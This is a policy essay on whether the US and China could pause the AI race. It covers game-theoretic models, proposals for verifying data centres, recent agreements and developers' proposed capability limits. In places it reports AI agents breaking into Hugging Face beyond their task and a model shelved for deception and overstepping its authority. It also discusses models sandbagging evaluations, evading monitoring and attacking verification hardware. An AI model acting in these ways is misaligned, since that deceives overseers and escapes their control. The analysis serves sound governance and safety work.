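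The nuclear laboratories suggest how this could change. Their directors report each year that the arsenal needs no test, and this is believable because they belong to the defence establishment and would presumably want a test if one were necessary. Nobody has a similar duty to report whether the armed forces need a more capable AI model. If experts with security clearances did, and concluded that existing models were good enough for defence, a president could slow development without appearing to ignore the military.

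## Whether a pause between AI rivals could last: models and verification

A president who accepted that existing AI systems were good enough for defence would still want to know whether China would stop too, and for how long. The United States and China have never paused AI development together, so the best evidence comes from formal models and from engineers' plans for checking how data centres are used. The formal models cannot predict how governments will behave, but they help identify what a pause would depend on.

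### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI without any agreement between them. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

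A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Cutting precautions improves a team's chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely if it wins. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, teams balance these effects by choosing a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or complete safety if that figure is above 1.

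The table applies the model's formulas to the case where μ is 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Information about rivals can increase the risk because a team that knows it has a close rival may realize that a small cut in safety could decide the race. When every team has full information, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by e, so a team with a very small lead takes almost no precautions. However, at low enmity, full information can be safer than private information, as in the table's top row. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking.

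This complicates arms control, because inspectors who verify a pause may also reveal to each government how close its rival is. That knowledge would do little harm while the pause held, but if the pause collapsed, two governments that knew they were level would have the strongest reason to neglect safety. The model doesn't include agreements, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a collapse would be.

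### A pause with a clock

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long two rival countries would choose to maintain a pause when one is six months behind the other. The follower does its own research and also borrows the leader's ideas. Borrowing closes about 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's early progress, but it fades as the gap narrows. The follower would therefore need 12 months, rather than six, to catch a leader that had stopped.

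During the pause, both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research. They also keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing power and closes the same gap faster. The leader must discover the programme and restart its own before the follower catches up. The time available to do this shrinks with every month the pause lasts, whereas the time for catching a cheat was fixed in the repeated game described earlier.

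Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances while its rival pauses, 1 if both advance and 0.6 if it pauses while its rival advances. These figures assume a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if both pause, 20 per cent if only one advances and 40 per cent if both do.

Let m be the rate at which monitoring would expose a secret programme, in findings per month, and w the number of months in which a finding is still useful. The chance of catching the programme in time is 1 − exp(−mw). A cheat caught in time ends up in an open race, so cheating does not pay if

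exp(−mw) × (3.2 − 1) ≤ 2.5 − 1, which means mw ≥ 0.383.

Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing and loses 27m to monitoring. Neither will accept a loss larger than the gain, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
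|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than accept the burden of monitoring. Gan also assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. This "leader window" is fixed, so it does not determine the date of the shift towards racing.

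Even while the agreement holds, it offers weak protection. Under the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating, a government would not gain by cheating on average, but one that tried anyway would be caught in time in only 32 per cent of cases. Catching 90 per cent of attempts in time would take 0.19 findings per month even at the start, more than three times what either country would pay for. Officials who expected successful cheating to be disastrous, as supporters of the hydrogen bomb did, would probably reject such an agreement.

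### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the model's range ends |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The leader window also shrinks as computing power grows | 12.4 |
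| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrations, and no evidence supports particular values for them, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The more reliable result is that the time to respond shrinks as long as computing power grows, even if the gap between the two countries' models stays the same.

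The six-month gap is also an assumption. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at roughly two to three months. A smaller gap would shorten the catch-up time, though China's shortage of computing power would lengthen it.

Governments that fully believed the warnings about a race would want a pause most, but would find it harder to deter cheating. In a separate simulation, Gan finds an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe if both countries race and 2.3 per cent if both keep a 36-month pause. With those risks, if the leading country caught its rival cheating, it would at first prefer waiting to racing, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

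### Plan A's five-year pause

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a detailed proposal for an AI agreement between the United States and China. The paper presents its "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, the two countries make a deal in 2029, raise the permitted level of AI together, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

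Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and locate about 98.5 per cent of existing ones. They would move these chips to licensed data centres that the other side could audit. Developers would also have to publish their research.

Gan's example does not apply directly to Plan A because it freezes AI at a much earlier stage, when it can automate programming. If it did apply directly, cooperation would fail about three and a half years before the pause was due to end. Plan A would also let other countries catch up, so the rivals would be closer to equals by 2035. In Gan's version with equal rivals, cooperation lasts only until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead is decisive.

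On the other hand, computing power would grow more slowly by then. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quotes figures from the plan which imply that computing power would double every one to three years after 2034, instead of every six months. Using those rates in Gan's formula for equal rivals, with his other values unchanged, moves the last date to between month 22 and month 60. A five-year pause would therefore be just about possible, but only at the slowest rate of growth.

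The chips built before 2035 are a bigger problem. Forethought, a research group, calculates that Plan A would increase the world's computing power about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. If the deal failed in 2033, an explosion that would once have taken a year might take two weeks, or a day if the deal failed in 2040.

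Forethought leans towards capping chips and letting software improve slowly. This would remove the time pressure Gan describes, because a secret programme would gain nothing by starting later. But software leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware does, and Forethought concedes that improving AI with more chips is probably safer.

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the plan's designers put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites their estimate of a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. The restart would come 11 years after the deal, so their estimate implies about even odds that the deal would last intact until then.

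### Racing as a trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to build superintelligence is self-defeating and that rival states would do better to cooperate. They start from the assumptions that lead others to favour a race, namely that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Under those assumptions, a state that is losing has reason to attack before its rival finishes. They argue that a race also makes the winner more likely to lose control of its AI and threatens liberal democracy.

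This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the United States can race and win safely, but it does not settle what to do if China races anyway. A government can agree that the race is a trap and still enter it because the alternative looks worse. In Gan's example, a country that answers a rival's advance doubles the risk of catastrophe, from 20 to 40 per cent, but gets a better payoff (1 instead of 0.6).

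Cooperation therefore depends on verification. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI, and that such a project would be separate from the rest of the economy. That might be true of an isolated government project, but it is much less true of OpenAI or Anthropic, which develop their most advanced models as part of a business that serves ordinary customers. Vaynman and Volpe found that agreements on earlier technologies were rarest when military and civilian uses looked alike and the technology was widespread.

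### Threatening the data centres

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang instead proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by attacking data centres. Because states would expect this, none would try to dominate the others. The proposal is attractive because states would not need to trust each other or sign a treaty.

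The best objection is that the threat may not be credible in time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. Either might take the risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in the other country, but by then it might be too late to attack.

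Plan A includes a similar threat, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes as a version of MAIM. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular "continue" messages from the other. If one side broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres.

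Forethought points out that this reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. If China caught the United States cheating, fear of losing its own data centres in return would discourage it from destroying American ones. Such an exchange would also leave China further behind, because both countries would be left with older chips held in reserve, and the United States would have about ten times as many. An automatic response would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of both economies.

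### Overtaken, at war or out of control

Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race combines three dangers. The United States could lose it. The race could lead to war, because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, and two governments might both expect to win. And the winner could lose control of the AI it had built. Since China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence, they want the United States to improve safety, both alone and with China, and to avoid provoking a race.

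Their case for acting alone is the most open to objection. In Gan's simulations, the global risk of catastrophe rises from 80 to 97 per cent when the leader caps its own monthly risk while its rival keeps racing. The cap slows the leader late in development, so the less careful rival catches up when the models are most dangerous.

Other forms of unilateral restraint work better. A 12-month pause that the leader spends on safety research reduces the global risk to 29 per cent. But that figure assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If both programmes run to completion, the same pause reduces the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent. The simulations support an early pause over a late slowdown, but also suggest that acting alone may achieve little if the rival really is racing.

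### What inspectors could check

Large data centres are the easiest part of an AI programme to verify, because they use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a limit on the computation that developers may use to train a model. To enforce the limit, inspectors would have to distinguish training from running models for customers, which they could not do by counting chips alone.

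*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes one way to collect the evidence. Devices on every cable into and out of a data centre would compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data itself. An auditor could later demand the data behind a particular hash, and the operator would send it to a secure facility, which would check compliance without showing the data to the auditor.

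*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes checking random samples of such records to limit the work involved. If an operator had falsified one record in a hundred, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree on a handful of inspections a year, but computers could run thousands of these checks without anyone entering the building.

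Kokotajlo's team expects the first equipment to cost less than $10 billion and to add at most about 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. Astral Codex Ten expects the technology to take one or two years to prepare. These estimates may be optimistic. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open questions about whether the devices can handle enough traffic and whether factories can make them quickly enough, and calls for demonstrations.

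### Better algorithms and hidden chips

Algorithmic progress is much harder to verify. A better algorithm lets developers train an equally capable model with fewer chips, and a researcher can carry the idea in their head. A fixed limit on computation therefore allows more capable models every year. Astral Codex Ten warns that AI that now takes a city-sized data centre to train might one day need only a university's computers, which inspectors could not realistically track. Banning algorithmic research would require monitoring researchers as well as computers.

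Hidden chips are the other gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, equals about a third of China's computing power. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found in September that restricted chips were still arriving through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen.

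Plan A relies partly on sales records to locate existing chips, but those records are least reliable for smuggled ones. It estimates that a secret project with the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. That could be right, because chips smuggled by 2025 will be a small share of the total in 2029 if the industry keeps growing. But the estimate also depends on how much the hidden project learns from everyone else, and Plan A would make research public. The plan tries to limit how much this helps a hidden project by improving AI mainly with more chips, which such a project would lack.

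### Data centres and nuclear test sites

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the trade-off between transparency and security among the main obstacles to an AI agreement. How serious the trade-off is depends on what the inspectors do. A chip count would probably expose less than a visit to a nuclear test site. It would reveal roughly how much computing power a country has, which outsiders can already estimate from chip sales and electricity use. It would also confirm where the data centres are, which would help an attacker, but buildings that large are hard to hide.

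Giving inspectors unrestricted access to AI computers would expose far more than a test-ban inspection would have. An inspector investigating a suspicious tremor in the Soviet Union might have learned something about nearby forces or the design of a bomb, but could not have acquired the bomb itself. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The data centre may also hold the private data of companies, citizens and the armed forces. Inspectors would have to watch it continuously, whereas the test-ban negotiators were discussing a few visits a year.

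Better equipment could reverse this comparison. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes hardware that could report how much computation a developer used and let auditors test a model without seeing its weights. Inspectors would then learn little beyond whether the developer was complying, and Coe and Vaynman found that an agreement is always possible under that condition. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory similarly limited what inspectors learned under the INF Treaty.

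But that sensor had to distinguish one missile from another, while this equipment would have to withstand attacks by the AI systems it monitors. Forethought warns that a cheating state could set millions of expert-level AIs to search the equipment for flaws. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in widely used cryptography make that warning more credible, because many of these designs depend on cryptography. Until the equipment has survived serious attempts to break it, governments will probably accept chip counts much more readily than checks on what the chips compute.

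## What Washington, Beijing and the developers have agreed so far

Washington and Beijing's agreements since 2024 cover who makes military decisions and how the two governments talk about AI. The two have not yet agreed to any limit that would need chip counts or tamper-proof hardware to verify. American developers have gone somewhat further, and in September 2026 OpenAI held back a model it had planned to release. None of this has clearly slowed frontier development. The clearest delay is the gap of about a month between that model's planned release and the arrival of its successor.

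| Step | What it limits | Can outsiders check it? | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Use | No | Very low |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Nothing (talks and reporting only) | Partly | Very low |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Use | No | Very low |
| American chip rules, November 2026 | China's development | Partly | Washington can repeal them alone |
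| White House accord, September 2026 | Nothing directly (safety checks) | Through auditors | Bad publicity |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release | Yes, but not use inside the company | Bad publicity |
| Proposed capability limits, November 2026 | Development | Only with access to the models | Not in force |

### Human control of weapons

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to promise, because the United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022 and few leaders want to hand that decision to a machine. The main military reason to do so is that an automatic system could retaliate after an attack had killed the leadership. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for this purpose.

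The statement leaves both countries free to use AI to interpret warnings and recommend a response. A president could therefore comply with it and still rely almost entirely on an AI system's output. Neither side can check the other's compliance without seeing its nuclear command systems, which a government would be extremely unlikely to show a rival.

In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi extended the idea to other military decisions. The most detailed public account comes from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who described the understanding on television the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one version he gave, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved.

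The broader version would require a person to take part whenever an air defence system chose a target. Under the narrower one, a commander could approve an operation and then let autonomous drones decide whom to attack. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

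The United States gave up little in either case, because Pentagon policy already requires human judgment over the use of force. A breach would also be very hard to detect. Survivors could report that a submarine had sunk their merchant ship without warning, but nobody watching a missile launch can tell whether a person approved it.

Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. He is probably right, because the understanding does not limit how fast either country can train more capable models. It might still make an accidental war less likely.

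### A dialogue and a hotline

The two governments had dealt with AI more directly during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House and the Chinese State Council both announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

The two governments use different names for the technology. The White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the White House said that both leaders agreed to the term. The State Council wrote "AI" throughout, as did the official news agency Xinhua in *Urgent* (2026). The White House also promised the next exchange "by" November, while Beijing promised it "in" November. These differences have little practical effect on a dialogue, but a treaty would need one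 definition of what it limits.

The more serious gap is the meaning of "incident". Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the White House did not define the term when it announced the channel (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It is hard to say, for example, whether the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found would count. A government that reported such a discovery would also reveal to its rival what its newest models can do.

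The channel could still be useful. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. If American agents did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and Washington would need a quick way to explain. The hotline Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963 served a similar purpose. It limited no weapons, although the two governments signed the test ban treaty less than two months later.

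Progress has been slow. American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. They agreed again in September to establish one, and in November Bessent announced that it had begun (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the Washington summit, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

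Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen Trump again rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

Beijing has been warmer in public, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)). But China is behind in AI and gives up little by praising the talks, and the September text doesn't commit it to any limit either. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell researcher quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), thinks both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but won't take "aggressive action together" because they value AI too much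 as a means of competing.

### Tighter chip rules in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power they could not import. Bessent said afterwards that this remote access "has been curtailed". Nvidia's H200 is still the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, and he said there had been few Chinese orders for it.

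Of the governments' recent steps, these rules come closest to limiting frontier development, but if they work, they will slow only Chinese developers. Bessent argued that American laboratories have to stay ahead because their lead is the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks.

The rules could help a slowdown by giving American companies a lead they could use to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner wanted, but they also strengthen China's push to make its own chips. Bessent thinks that push explains the weak demand for the H200, though he also thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind.

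Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### What American developers promised

Several developers became more worried in the summer of 2026 about how fast AI was advancing. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to improve its models more slowly (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group might be able to take over much of the internet.

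In an essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with China. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and he named no model that Anthropic would delay, though ABC News described the essay as announcing a "precautionary slowdown".

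The evaluators matter because a promise to go slower is worth little if only the company can tell whether it is being kept. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they had started work by November. He also outlined a law with speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

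The White House preferred self-regulation. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team test its controls, hire an outside auditor, and give an independent board committee oversight of the whole system (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

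An auditor under the accord would check whether a company's controls work, so a company with excellent controls could pass every audit while speeding up its AI development. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### The model OpenAI held back

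In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

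This is the best example so far of a leading developer giving up something valuable for safety. Competitors could sell newer models while OpenAI waited, and the company had investors to satisfy. Basu cites a report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding at the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written earlier that month that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness".

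But OpenAI held back a release, and most of a model's development happens before release. A company can learn from a model it never sells and use it internally to help build the next one. Customers would notice if OpenAI sold GPT-6.1 Astra, but they cannot see what OpenAI does with it internally. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode supports the company's statement that its stricter requirements are slowing releases, but it is much weaker evidence that its research has slowed.

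### A limit based on prediction

OpenAI's next proposal would apply to development itself. It relies on a measure of how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to teach it to solve problems and write code. Pretraining loss measures only the first stage. For N tokens of text that the model has not seen before,

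loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.25. Its loss is then about 0.73. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.1, so the model was roughly as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. A better predictor has a lower loss.

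On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He proposed that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI meets a standard they have agreed in advance. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

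Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November and proposed a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. In early December this was still a proposal, and OpenAI had not stopped at any limit of its own.

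The measure's clear advantage over a cap on computing power is that it would reveal much of the progress that comes from better algorithms, as a METR commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out. But Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, that kind of knowledge can lead close rivals to take more risks.

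### How developers could get round it

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

A limit on loss misses whatever a model learns in the second stage. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, gives the figures. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, but Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability scores them at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

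Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A developer might, for instance, save the kind of text used in the test for a later stage of training. Companies usually want high scores on tests, and auditors know how to look for inflated ones, but here they would have to catch a company that was deliberately scoring badly.

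Kaplan also worries that if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, much as the 1963 treaty moved nuclear tests underground. He considers reinforcement learning more likely than pretraining to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and has evidence that flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents.

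In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download, and tracked how capability scores changed over time among those with the same loss. The scores still rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the best models would otherwise gain ten points in a year, they would still gain about five under a limit that everyone obeyed. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies exactly to OpenAI or Anthropic. The limit would probably slow progress less than he estimated, because companies that had reached it would work harder on everything it didn't cover.

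A shared limit on loss would also require developers to measure loss the same way. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.8 and about 0.63. A minimum allowed loss of 0.7 per token would stop only the second model. Developers could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

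The other weaknesses are harder to fix. Kaplan wants developers to track three more things: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together these measures would leave less room for displacement, but they are harder to reduce to one number, and a company could make a model underperform on them. Embedded evaluators could watch for this, which is one reason to have them in place before agreeing on a limit.

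American companies would also need their government's help. Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination on pace are "legally challenging", presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree. Chinese developers could join such a limit only if Beijing allowed it. Outsiders could check part of their compliance without visiting China by measuring the loss of base models that Chinese companies release openly, but they could not measure models kept private.
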